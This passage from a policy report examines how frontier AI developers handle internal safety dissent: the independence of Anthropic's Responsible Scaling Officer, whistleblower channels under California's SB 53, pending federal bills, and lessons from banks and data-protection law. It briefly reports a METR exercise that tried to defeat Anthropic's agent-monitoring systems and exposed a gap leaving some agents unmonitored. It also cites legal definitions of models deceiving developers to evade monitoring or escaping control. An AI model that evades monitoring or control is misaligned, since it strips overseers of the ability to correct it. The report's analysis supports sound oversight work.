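| No product or research duties | No such rule, and the officer named in 2024 is also chief science officer |
| Non-executive directors appoint and remove the officer | The policy does not state who does either |
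| Pay not tied to releases | No rule on pay, and the officer named in 2024 is a co-founder |
| Direct access to the board | The officer and the chief executive send the board their decisions, with no stated right for the officer to meet directors alone |
| Substitute recipient | A director must be among the recipients of a report about the officer's conduct |

Anthropic announced in October 2024 that Jared Kaplan would take over as Responsible Scaling Officer from Sam McCandlish, another co-founder. According to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025), Kaplan guides the company's long-term research and, with other senior technical leaders, oversees the development of its foundation models. This arrangement is nearly the opposite of what the Basel Committee recommends for banks. Its advantage is that a chief science officer can understand a disputed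 test without help and has the standing to stop a project, while an outsider with a perfect reporting line might lack both the expertise and the standing.

An officer whom executives can replace has to consider the risk of being replaced whenever a release is in doubt. Executives could hand the post to a colleague and call it a reorganisation, without dismissing anyone. If only non-executive directors could replace the officer, they would at least have to ask why the company wanted the change.

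Pay may be the hardest part to satisfy. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October 2026 with an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion, and that its seven co-founders hold shares with extra voting power. A ban on release bonuses would do little to reduce the financial incentive of an officer with a founder's stake. Even an ordinary employee of several years may own enough shares to care about the next launch. A catastrophe would hurt the share price too, but the gain from a release is nearer and more certain. Anthropic's policy recognises this problem for outside reviewers of its Risk Reports. Neither they nor anyone above them in their organisation may have a financial interest in the company or a close personal relationship with anyone who works there, which would rule out a co-founder.

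### Who hears a complaint about a founder

In 2024 Anthropic staff and outside critics discussed the reporting process publicly online. An employee explained that reports went by default to the officer, who was then McCandlish. Anyone who did not trust him could go to the board instead. The director responsible was Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

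A critic wanted the option of contacting a director other than the chief executive and his sister, in case a complaint concerned him. The employee expected the sister to handle such a complaint properly, but accepted that contacting her about her brother might be uncomfortable. He wrote that he would email another director himself and would suggest adding that option. Others asked whether any director was independent enough of the founders to give a complaint a fair hearing. One thought outsiders should assume that a chief executive has basically chosen the board unless there is evidence otherwise. Another pointed out that the trust had formally selected one director and investors had apparently selected another.

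The current policy only partly answers the critics. When a report concerns the officer, one recipient must be a director, but that director can be an executive. Daniela Amodei still sits on the board, so naming her would satisfy the rule. The policy has no equivalent provision for reports about the chief executive, who decides with the officer whether risk assessments are adequate.

Anthropic now has directors who could receive complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer or a founder. The Standard reports that its board has a safety and risk committee made up of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, is the lead independent director. Anthropic could name any of them as the recipient by changing a line in the policy, which should not be difficult for a listed company with a trust that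 elects most of its board.

### From the officer to the board, and then to government

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* has the most developed account of what should happen after a concern reaches a safety officer, and it recommends escalation in steps. It covers the findings of outside evaluators who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's, but not dissent among the staff.

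1. The evaluators report significant concerns to a senior employee responsible for safety, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. That person is accountable for reviewing the findings and overseeing the company's response.

2. Particularly serious or unresolved concerns go to an independent oversight body. This could be the board, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

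3. In exceptional cases, such as an imminent threat to safety or a possible breach of the law, the evaluators write to a government body with few redactions.

Each step is meant to make up for a weakness in the one before. Reporting to a named employee gets a finding beyond the team being evaluated, but does not help if that employee is unwilling to act or lacks the power to. Directors can act if they are independent enough and have the power to compel the company. Government can investigate when directors fail. But developers may be less willing to host outside evaluators who could report to government, and the paper acknowledges that this step will be difficult to establish while assessments are voluntary.

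METR carried out the first embedded assessment in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR's public report describes no formal procedure for escalation. Anthropic took less than 24 hours to fix one of the bugs METR found, which had left some agents' activity unmonitored. But a company that agrees with a finding can act quickly without any procedure, so the episode is weak evidence of what would have happened if Anthropic had disputed the finding.

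A developer could extend these steps to its own employees. The evaluator would then go to the officer first, and to the directors if the officer rejected her concern. But the paper does not specify how serious a concern must be to move up a step, which is what she and her research lead disagree about. It also sets no deadlines, so the officer could still be looking into her concern on the tenth day without having formally rejected it. A developer would need a rule that a threshold dispute counts as unresolved after, say, three days.

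Embedded evaluators could help her in another way. The paper recommends letting them interview staff and use internal messaging channels, so she could tell them about the dispute, and they could report it to the officer as their own finding. This would give her a second way to raise concerns outside her management, though only on subjects the assessment covered.

### What happened at banks

The best-known study of where a risk officer should report is *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (2012) by Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid. It compares American banks' share returns and return on equity during the crisis of 2007–08. Banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board did significantly better than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive or someone else, though this mostly meant smaller losses because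 share prices were collapsing. The comparison is more useful for designing an officer's post than Ellul and Yerramilli's score, which combined several features of risk management, because it isolates the reporting line.

As in Ellul and Yerramilli's study, a cautious board might explain both the reporting line and the smaller losses. The researchers controlled for the board's size and independence and the chief executive's shareholding, but could not control for the directors' caution. They too measured outcomes for shareholders, not for the public.

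They also found that standard measures of good governance, such as having more independent directors, mostly had either no significant relationship with performance in the crisis or a negative one. This should make supporters of independence more careful, because independent directors can want growth as much as executives do. HBOS's directors had approved the strategy that its risk officer was warning about, so a direct line to the board would have helped the officer little.

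The Federal Reserve requires chief risk officers at large American banks to report to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee, and requires their pay to be consistent with an objective assessment of risk. Reporting to both keeps the officer close enough to management to know what is going on. Under this arrangement, a chief executive who wants to withhold a warning has to persuade the officer not to mention it to the committee, which is riskier than editing a report.

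### A job that the employer may not take away

European data protection law gives one employee stronger protection than bank rules do. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, public bodies must appoint a data protection officer, and so must companies whose main business involves monitoring people or handling sensitive data on a large scale. The officer advises the organisation, monitors whether it obeys the law, and reports directly to its highest level of management. The organisation may not tell the officer how to carry out these tasks, or dismiss or penalise the officer for performing them. Under European regulators' guidance, delaying a promotion can count as a penalty, and so can threatening a penalty.

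The weakness is that the rule covers only dismissal "for performing" them, and an employer can give another reason. In 2018 Leistritz, a German engineering company, dismissed its data protection officer after a few months, saying it was restructuring and would outsource the work. HBOS had also attributed Paul Moore's departure to a restructuring. But German law goes further than the regulation. If an employer is required to appoint an officer, it can dismiss that officer only for a serious cause, even if the dismissal is unrelated to data protection. This protection lasts for a year after the officer leaves the post. The German courts found the Leistritz dismissal invalid, and in 2022 the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that countries may have such a strict rule, as long as employers can still remove an officer who is unqualified or fails to do the job.

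The German rule seems the better model for an AI developer because the officer would not have to prove a motive, which Moore never managed to do. But the company would have to put the protection in the officer's contract, since an employee cannot easily sue over a voluntary safety framework.

The law also limits a data protection officer's other roles. In 2023 the Court of Justice held, in another German case, that the officer may not have a second role that involves deciding why and how the organisation processes personal data. Belgium's regulator had already fined a company €50,000 in 2020 because its data protection officer also ran compliance, risk management and audit. By the same standard, a Responsible Scaling Officer could not lead research, because the officer would be monitoring decisions they had helped make. For the same reason, the officer probably could not approve releases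 either, although Anthropic's policy deliberately combines that task with monitoring.

Evidence on how well these rules work is mixed. In January 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, reported on a coordinated survey by 25 of them that drew more than 17,000 responses. Most of the data protection officers who responded said they had the necessary skills and received no instructions on how to do their job. The regulators also found that some officers had too few resources, had conflicting duties, or did not report to the top of the organisation as the law requires. The survey answers came from the organisations and officers themselves, and an officer who has learned to avoid certain subjects could truthfully report receiving no instructions.

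### The case against an independent officer

An independent officer would still be one person, and an evaluator's concern would go no further if that person were careless, on holiday or persuaded by the research lead. Strong protection from dismissal would also make a poor officer harder to replace. Anthropic's policy reduces the risk of a concern stopping with the officer by letting staff report to more than one recipient, and a developer should keep that feature however independent its officer is. Directors could also ask for a list of every report the officer closed, with a one-sentence reason for each.

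A more serious objection is that an officer with no research duties loses touch with how researchers run tests, and after two years may understand a disputed evaluation no better than a lawyer would. HBOS's risk directors had no background in risk and were poorly placed to challenge the people who did the lending. A developer could appoint a former researcher for a fixed term and bar them from returning to a research post for a year or two afterwards, so that the officer has no future boss to please. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests similar cooling-off periods for outside evaluators, but acknowledges that they would make recruitment harder. Few people have the right experience, and most of them could earn far more by building models.

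Some executives would object that an independent officer weakens their responsibility. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer both have to approve a Risk Report, so it is clear who is to blame for a bad decision. If a separate officer oversaw the safety framework, a research lead might leave a marginal test result to the officer. Data protection law partly answers this objection, because the organisation remains responsible for obeying the law and the data protection officer only advises and monitors.

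A developer could go further by splitting the post. One executive would implement the framework, approve releases and answer for the results, as Anthropic's officer does now. A separate officer, appointed by the non-executive directors, would hear disputes but have no power to approve anything. That officer could refer a dispute to directors and hold a release for a few days while they considered it. Schuett's warning against splitting an executive's role between two people applies less here, because the two would have different tasks and only one could decide that a model was ready.

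### The evaluator and two kinds of officer

Suppose the evaluator's company, like Anthropic, has a Responsible Scaling Officer who is also its chief science officer, and she writes to him on the second day. He can read the test logs himself that evening and, if he agrees with her, stop the release the next morning, because he approves deployments and the research lead works for him. An auditor or a board committee would struggle to act that fast.

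But he has probably spent months on this model and told the chief executive that it would be ready. He also knows the research lead's work better than hers. If he sides with the lead, even sincerely, the company will record her report as unsubstantiated. She can still approach an executive who does not report to him, but to be sure of reaching a director, she would have to present her concern as a complaint about the officer's conduct. That would turn a disagreement about a cyber test into an accusation against one of the most powerful people in the company. Many of the employees whom Milliken and her colleagues interviewed had stayed silent about much less serious matters.

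An independent officer would start more slowly. On the third day she asks the research lead to explain in writing why he discounted the score. She cannot judge his answer alone, so she brings in a specialist who has not worked on the model and already has clearance to see the logs. By the sixth day she has the evaluator's statement, the lead's reply and the specialist's opinion. She places a hold on the release and sends all three to the chair of the risk committee.

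This works if the specialist thinks the evaluator may be right. If the specialist agrees with the lead, the officer could close the case in good conscience, and the directors would again hear nothing until the next quarterly update. Her independence means only that nobody has pressured her. The evaluator also needs the officer to be required to forward any unresolved dispute about a threshold, with the evaluator's statement and the officer's view of it, which would help the chair dismiss weak cases quickly.

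The five parts of independence protect the officer's job but not the evaluator's. A developer could borrow from German law and require its non-executive directors to agree before it dismisses or demotes anyone who has taken a dispute to the officer in the past year. The officer would also need to see the evaluator's next performance review before it became final, because the research lead will probably write it.

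## Anonymous reporting channels that lead to directors

The evaluator could take her concern to a risk officer, an auditor or a Responsible Scaling Officer, but each would decide whether it went any further. A reporting channel open to any employee would let her raise it without first persuading one of them. If the channel also accepts anonymous reports, it may help people like those in Milliken's study who kept quiet for fear of labels such as "troublemaker". California has required large frontier developers to run such a channel since January 2026. Companies listed in the United States have run them for accounting complaints since the early 2000s.

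### The Right to Warn letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI, and six signed anonymously, including four current OpenAI employees. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed by name, had put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement.

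The signatories wrote that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight and that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" would not change this. They still asked each company to set up a "verifiably anonymous process" for current and former employees to raise concerns about risk with the board, with regulators, and with an independent organisation with relevant expertise.

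Employees need a way to verify that a reporting channel is anonymous, because a promise of anonymity is hard to check. A web form opened on a company laptop may record who opened it, whatever the policy promises. Employees could trust the process more if an outside firm ran it and they could reach it from their own phones. Sending the same concern to several recipients, including a regulator, would also help, because directors who know that a regulator has read a report have more reason to answer it.

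The signatories also asked companies not to forbid criticism about risk or punish it by withholding vested equity. They wanted staff to be able to raise concerns openly, as long as trade secrets stayed protected. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risk after other processes have failed. In return, the signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process existed, employees should use it before going public. Until then, they wanted to remain free to go public.

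This gives companies a practical reason to build a good channel, since employees would otherwise talk to journalists. TIME reported that Lawrence Lessig, the group's lawyer, called employees "an important line of safety defense". The request covers any "risk-related" concern, so the evaluator's dispute would qualify. But the signatories did not ask for a deadline or a duty to reply, both of which she needs.

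### Who can use California's channel, and for what

Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed an earlier frontier AI bill in September 2024 and asked a group of academics for guidance. The resulting paper, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues' *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), named whistleblower protections among the main ways to make developers more transparent. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and according to Digital Policy Alert it took effect on 1 January 2026.

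AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the act, contains the full rules. They apply to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. All must refrain from retaliation, but only the large ones, which together with their affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous year, must provide an anonymous channel.

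The act reserves the channel for a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These include deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring. The evaluator presumably qualifies, because her job is to test for dangerous capabilities. An engineer who trains models and notices something odd might not, and the act does not mention contractors. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report a breach of SB 53, but their employer does not have to offer them the anonymous channel.

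A covered employee can report on two grounds. One is a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" that results from a catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also do the harm in one of three ways:

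- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a serious crime if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

The evaluator's test measured how much the model helps people carry out cyberattacks. The act's definition covers expert help only for weapons, and covers cyberattacks only if the model acts largely by itself. A model that made a human hacker much more dangerous could therefore fall outside the definition, even if the hacker caused billions of dollars of damage. The evaluator would have to argue that the model could also attack without human direction, which her test may not have measured.

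The other ground is that the company has violated SB 53's requirement that large developers comply with their own published safety frameworks. Releasing the model without the required safeguards looks like a violation. The company could object that the act defines a framework as a set of measures against catastrophic risk, so a threshold for assisting human hackers is a voluntary extra. It could also object that it hasn't violated anything yet, because the release is ten days away. A court might reject both arguments, since the act instructs judges to interpret it liberally, but she would be relying on a court to do so when she filed her report.

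A person can use the channel if she believes her concern in good faith, and she is protected from retaliation if she has "reasonable cause to believe" it, even if she turns out to be wrong about the model.

### What happens to a report

The act requires the developers it covers to provide a "reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports, but it does not define "reasonable" or specify who runs the process or investigates the reports. A developer could assign both tasks to its legal department, despite the conflict of interest.

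Whoever runs an anonymous reporting channel must update the person who made a report at least monthly on the investigation and on what the company has done. Because the company doesn't know that person's name, it needs a two-way system, such as a website where they log in with a case number. Investigators can also use the system to ask them questions.

At least once a quarter, the company must share "the disclosures and responses" with its officers and directors. Taken literally, this means the reports themselves, so a cautious manager could not reduce a report to a line about the margin of error. Companies may read the phrase more loosely and send a summary.

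Officers receive the reports as well as directors, but the company does not have to share a report with an officer or director whose alleged wrongdoing it describes. This exception would not apply to the evaluator's report, because she has no wrongdoing to allege. If the chief scientific officer had agreed with her research lead's reading of the test, he would still receive her report and would probably guess who had written it. The research lead is unlikely to be an officer, so he probably has no right to see the report, but investigators would have to speak to him to find out what happened.

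### If the company punishes her

SB 53 bans retaliation, as well as policies and contracts that stop a covered employee from disclosing the two kinds of problem to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or a covered colleague with power to investigate or correct the issue. A director probably counts as someone with authority over her, although the act does not mention directors here. The act does not protect disclosures to journalists or to the independent organisation that the Right to Warn signatories wanted.

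If the evaluator loses her job, she must show that her report more likely than not contributed to the decision. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. She can ask for a temporary court order during the case, and the judge must consider whether her treatment would discourage colleagues from speaking up. An appeal does not suspend the order. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her legal fees.

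This burden of proof could have helped Paul Moore at HBOS, because the bank would have needed strong evidence that its restructuring was the real reason for his departure. Sayidali and colleagues describe a more recent dispute, in which OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and outsiders cannot tell which account is correct. SB 53 would probably not have helped her, because her reported concerns were about a consumer product rather than catastrophic risk.

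The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that breaks its own framework. That penalty does not cover the duty to provide an anonymous channel, because it is in a separate chapter of the Labor Code for which the act sets no fine. A developer with a poor channel therefore mainly risks a lawsuit from an employee.

### Bills in Congress

Federal law could fill some of these gaps. Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on 15 May 2025, and it would cover employees across the industry. Its main sponsor is Senator Chuck Grassley, and 22 whistleblower and AI groups support it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), the bill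 would protect former employees and independent contractors as well as current employees, and its definition of an "AI violation" includes a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger.

The evaluator would qualify more easily under this bill than under SB 53, because the bill covers any "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, with no minimum number of victims. Sayidali and colleagues, who support the bill, point out that the same standard has protected federal employees for decades and that courts have not required a catastrophe before someone may speak up. The bill would also stop employers from forcing retaliation disputes into private arbitration. However, it would not require any company to build a reporting channel or show reports to its directors.

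Congress has not passed the whistleblower bill. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reported that the House passed its version of the defence bill in July, while the Senate failed to get enough votes to begin debate. In late September Grassley tried to pass the whistleblower bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single senator can block. Legal 500 still listed the bill as pending on 5 November.

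The bill will lapse if it does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Coons could reintroduce the bill as a member of the majority, but it would have to start again in committee.

The Great American AI Act, a June 2026 House draft with its own whistleblower protections, has since become 11 narrower bills. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, would replace state frontier safety laws, including California's SB 53, with federal ones, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that a revised version would override only less strict state laws, but it is unclear how Congress would compare state and federal whistleblower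 rules.

### The accounting hotline

After the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 301 requires the audit committee of every listed company to set up procedures for complaints about accounting, internal accounting controls and auditing, including a way for employees to raise such concerns confidentially and anonymously. Stock exchanges may not list a company that fails to comply. The Securities and Exchange Commission's 2003 rules left the design to companies, and many hired outside firms to run a telephone line and a website.

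Enron's case shows why Congress gave directors the job of overseeing complaints. In August 2001 Sherron Watkins, a vice president, sent the chief executive an anonymous letter warning about the company's accounts. He passed it to Enron's usual law firm, which had worked on some of the transactions she questioned. The firm advised that the facts did not justify a wider independent investigation. Under section 301, a committee of independent directors would have been responsible for how the company handled her complaint.

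In this respect the older law is stronger than SB 53, which lets the company choose who runs the channel and sends the results to directors only afterwards. But the older law covers only accounting and auditing. Anthropic's stock market listing would therefore require its audit committee to take anonymous complaints about revenue, but not about models.

Companies often use one hotline for everything from expense fraud to harassment, so a listed developer's line might well accept the evaluator's report, but the legal duty to have directors oversee its handling would still not apply. The simplest solution would be for a developer to extend its procedure for accounting complaints to cover breaches of its safety framework and make the board's risk committee responsible for those reports.

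### More reports, fewer lawsuits

The largest study of internal hotlines found that heavy use is, if anything, a sign of a well-run company. Executives may fear the reverse, that an easy channel will bring a flood of complaints and make the company look badly run. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, 2020) covered more than a million reports from roughly a thousand listed American companies, using records from NAVEX Global, which runs reporting systems for other companies.

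Companies whose employees used the reporting system more had fewer material lawsuits and paid smaller fines and settlements afterwards. According to the researchers' 2018 article in Harvard Business Review, an increase of one standard deviation in use was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% lower settlements over three years. That increase is roughly the difference between an average company and one with more use than five in six companies.

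The number of reports depends on how much goes wrong and how willing employees are to report it. If one company has 50 problems and its staff report 40% of them, its directors see 20 reports. If another has 200 problems and its staff report 5%, its directors see 10, so it looks better despite having four times as many problems. Directors at a frontier developer who receive no reports for a year should therefore ask whether employees know about the channel and trust it.

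The study cannot establish that hotlines prevent lawsuits. Staff who trust their managers probably use the hotline more, and the same managers may treat customers and employees better in other ways, which would reduce lawsuits with or without a hotline. The researchers could control for measurable differences such as company size, but trust is hard to measure. Every company in the data was a client of the same provider, so the study compares heavier users with lighter ones and does not include companies with no system. A large share of hotline reports concern personnel matters, such as a manager's treatment of staff, and reports of disagreements between experts about a technical test are rare.

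Welch and Stubben reported in 2020 that companies substantiated second-hand reports about 50% more often than first-hand ones, even though many managers dismiss second-hand reports as gossip. A colleague who had heard about the cyber dispute could file the report so that the evaluator would not have to.

### Named or anonymous

Earlier work on retaliation makes anonymity seem essential. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. In 82% of the cases that a named employee exposed, the employee claimed to have lost their job, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. These were famous frauds, so the figure should be read with the same caution as Beri and Baker's.

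Surveys of ordinary workers give very different estimates of how often people suffer retaliation for reporting misconduct. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American non-profit, found a rate of 44% in its 2017 survey and 79% in its 2020 survey. Retaliation is unlikely to have risen that much in three years, so some of the difference presumably comes from how the survey measured it. Even the lower rate is high enough to worry anyone deciding whether to put their name on a report.

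However, companies in NAVEX's annual benchmarks have substantiated about a third of anonymous reports in recent years, compared with roughly half of named ones. Only about a third of anonymous reporters checked back to see whether investigators had questions. Part of the gap in substantiation rates may come from weaker reports, because people with a grudge or a rumour may prefer not to sign. Part of it may also come from readers trusting anonymous reports less. When Cynthia Guthrie, Carolyn Norman and Jacob Rose (2012) gave chief audit executives hypothetical allegations, the executives found the anonymous ones less credible.

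Anonymity would hurt the evaluator's credibility less than most people's, since investigators can check her claim against the test logs. But it would also protect her less, because only a few people know those logs.

Anonymity can weaken an employee's legal protection against retaliation. To win a retaliation case, she would have to show that the managers who punished her knew or suspected that she had made the report, and they could respond that it was anonymous. A company could avoid this problem by having an outside firm record her identity and the date of the report, and withhold both from the company unless she asks for their release. She would then have evidence that she made the report if she needed it, and her managers would not know in the meantime that it was hers.

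### Wells Fargo's ethics line

Wells Fargo, an American bank, had an ethics hotline throughout a scandal in which branch employees opened accounts that customers had not asked for. Its retail division, the Community Bank, had set sales goals that many branch employees could not meet any other way. In September 2016 the bank agreed to pay $185 million to two federal regulators and the city of Los Angeles. It later estimated that staff might have opened up to 3.5 million unauthorised accounts.

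Employees had been reporting sales misconduct for years. In April 2017, the bank's independent directors published an investigation by the law firm Shearman & Sterling. It describes a 2004 memorandum in which the bank's internal investigators counted 63 allegations of sales misconduct in 2000 and projected 680 for 2004. The investigators recommended that the bank consider reducing or eliminating sales goals, but the bank kept the goals.

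According to the investigation, the bank's lawyers, human resources staff and auditors took a "transactional" approach, handling each complaint separately and missing the pattern. They typically asked whether an employee had broken the rules and, if so, dismissed them. The bank dismissed some 5,300 people for sales misconduct over about five years. The hotline thus helped the bank punish junior staff, while the executives who had set the sales goals kept those goals in place.

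Reports to directors were misleading as well as incomplete. The investigation found that management did not identify sales practices to the board as a noteworthy risk until 2014. In May 2015, the board's risk committee heard that the bank had dismissed 230 employees, and directors learned of the 5,300 dismissals only from the 2016 settlement. Carrie Tolstedt, the head of the Community Bank, pleaded guilty in 2023 to obstructing a bank examination. She had approved a memorandum that left out how many employees had lost their jobs.

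The directors' account of what they knew deserves some scepticism because they had commissioned the investigation of their own board. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the bank's main federal regulator, reviewed its own failures the same month and was harder on the directors, finding that since at least 2005 they had received regular reports in which sales misconduct was the largest category of ethics-line cases. In January 2010 an examiner asked Tolstedt about 700 whistleblower complaints related to the bank's incentive plans, but the review found no evidence that examiners then required the bank to analyse the problem.

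The two accounts are compatible. Directors who see a table in which sales misconduct is the largest category of complaints every quarter learn that employees misbehave and that the hotline catches them, but not why the employees do it. SB 53's wording is better in this respect, if companies follow it literally, because a director who had read fifty reports from Wells Fargo branches would have noticed how many mentioned the sales goals.

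Some people who used the line also lost their jobs. In April 2017 the US labour department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which handles complaints of retaliation under Sarbanes-Oxley, ordered Wells Fargo to reinstate a manager and pay him about $5.4 million. The bank had dismissed him in 2010, about seven years before the order, after he reported suspected fraud to his superiors and the ethics hotline. Wells Fargo disputed the finding.

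The Wells Fargo case also qualifies Stubben and Welch's result. Frequent reports may be a healthy sign when a company uses them to find causes, but if it uses them only to find culprits, they may keep increasing until someone outside notices the problem.

### A British director responsible for whistleblowing

British regulators tried to prevent this kind of failure by making one director responsible for whistleblowing. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, which had investigated HBOS and heard from Paul Moore, recommended this for banks in 2013. The FCA and PRA then required the larger banks and insurers to appoint a "whistleblowers' champion" by March 2016. Among deposit-takers, the rule covers those with assets of £250 million or more.

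The champion must be a non-executive director if the firm has one. This director oversees the integrity, independence and effectiveness of the firm's whistleblowing arrangements, including protection from victimisation, and makes sure the board receives a report on them at least once a year. The firm's channel must accept any kind of concern from anyone, a much broader scope than that of either American law. The champion does not have to handle cases or read each one. But regulators can hold the champion personally accountable if the system is bad, whereas SB 53 gives no individual director that responsibility.

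In June 2016, three months after the deadline for appointing champions, Barclays received anonymous letters criticising a senior appointment and the role of the chief executive, Jes Staley, in it. Staley asked the bank's security staff to identify the author of one letter, but they failed. The board found out in early 2017 after an employee raised the matter internally. In 2018 the FCA and PRA fined Staley £642,430, and he kept his job.

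The episode supports both sides. A chief executive who tried to identify an anonymous critic had clearly not absorbed the new rules, and having a champion did not stop him. But another employee reported him, the report reached directors, and they told the regulators. An AI developer in California might need technical safeguards to prevent such an attempt, because SB 53 requires an anonymous process but does not expressly forbid executives to try to work out who used it. A court might treat an attempt as retaliation, or as proof that the process was not reasonable.

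Beyond individual cases, there is little evidence of the rule's effects. The British charity Protect examined 352 cases from 2017 to 2019 in which financial services staff had sought its advice. About 70% of these people said they had been victimised, lost their job or felt forced to resign. This is discouraging because the rule was already in force, but people contact Protect when things have already gone wrong, and the figures do not separate firms with champions from firms without them. No published study appears to have compared similar firms before and after the rule.

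### Ten days under SB 53

The evaluator's employer is large enough that SB 53 requires it to have an anonymous reporting channel. She uses it on the first day, attaches her test results and cites the company's failure to follow its framework. The company accepts her report, but the law gives it more time to respond than she can wait.

| Event | When it has to happen |
| --- | --- |
| The company releases the model | Day 10, unless someone delays it |
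| She receives a first update on the investigation | By about day 30 |
| Officers and directors receive her report | Once in each quarter, so possibly months later |

Under the quarterly rule, a company can share reports on the first day of one quarter and the last day of the next, so a report that arrives on the second day of the first quarter could wait almost six months.

Going outside the company is faster but may not stop a model's release. An employee can call the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline on the first day, and she is protected from retaliation even if she hasn't tried the internal channel first. State lawyers might then call the company, which could be enough to make executives reconsider. But SB 53 does not let the state block a release, and the fine for breaking a framework is at most $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company with more than $500 million in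 revenue. The temporary court order she can seek would protect her job but not delay the release.

The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessment when it releases the model. The act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Her research lead's reading of the test probably meets both conditions, so the company could leave her view out of the summary without breaking the law.

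A developer can improve on the legal minimum with a few small changes. Its reporting form could ask whether the concern affects an upcoming company decision and, if so, when that decision is due. If the date is less than a month away, the system could send the report to the investigators and the chair of the board's risk committee at the same time. The company could also open the channel to contractors and to employees outside the act's definition, who would otherwise have to find a covered colleague willing to report for them. The chair would still need the power to delay a release, which a reporting channel cannot provide.

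## The EU Code of Practice and the White House accord

California's SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel, but it does not require them to have an audit department, a risk officer or a board committee. Two voluntary texts deal with those structures. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, divides responsibility for risk much as the three lines model does. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the leaders of six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, commits the companies to internal checks, outside auditors and a board committee.

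### The law behind the Code

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm. The threshold is currently 10^25 computing operations in training, a tenth of SB 53's. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the Act is vague about how these companies should assess and reduce the risks. The Code's safety and security chapter explains how to do this. Companies may show compliance with the Act in other ways, but ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes the Code as the default and straightforward way.

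The European Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. No Chinese developer was on the list.

The Act's rules for these models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now request information, demand access to a model or order its recall, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, as the law firm BCLP notes.

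A company that signs the Code and then neglects part of it does not automatically break the law, because the Commission would have to show a breach of the Act itself. Article 55(1), the provision behind the Code's commitment on responsibilities, requires companies to assess and mitigate systemic risk but does not mention risk committees or dissent by staff. The Commission could still treat a missing committee as a sign of poor risk management, and a signatory would find it awkward to argue that a structure it had promised was unnecessary. The enforcement powers are only a few months old, so it is hard to predict how closely the Commission will examine a developer's internal organisation.

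### Responsibility for risk under Commitment 8

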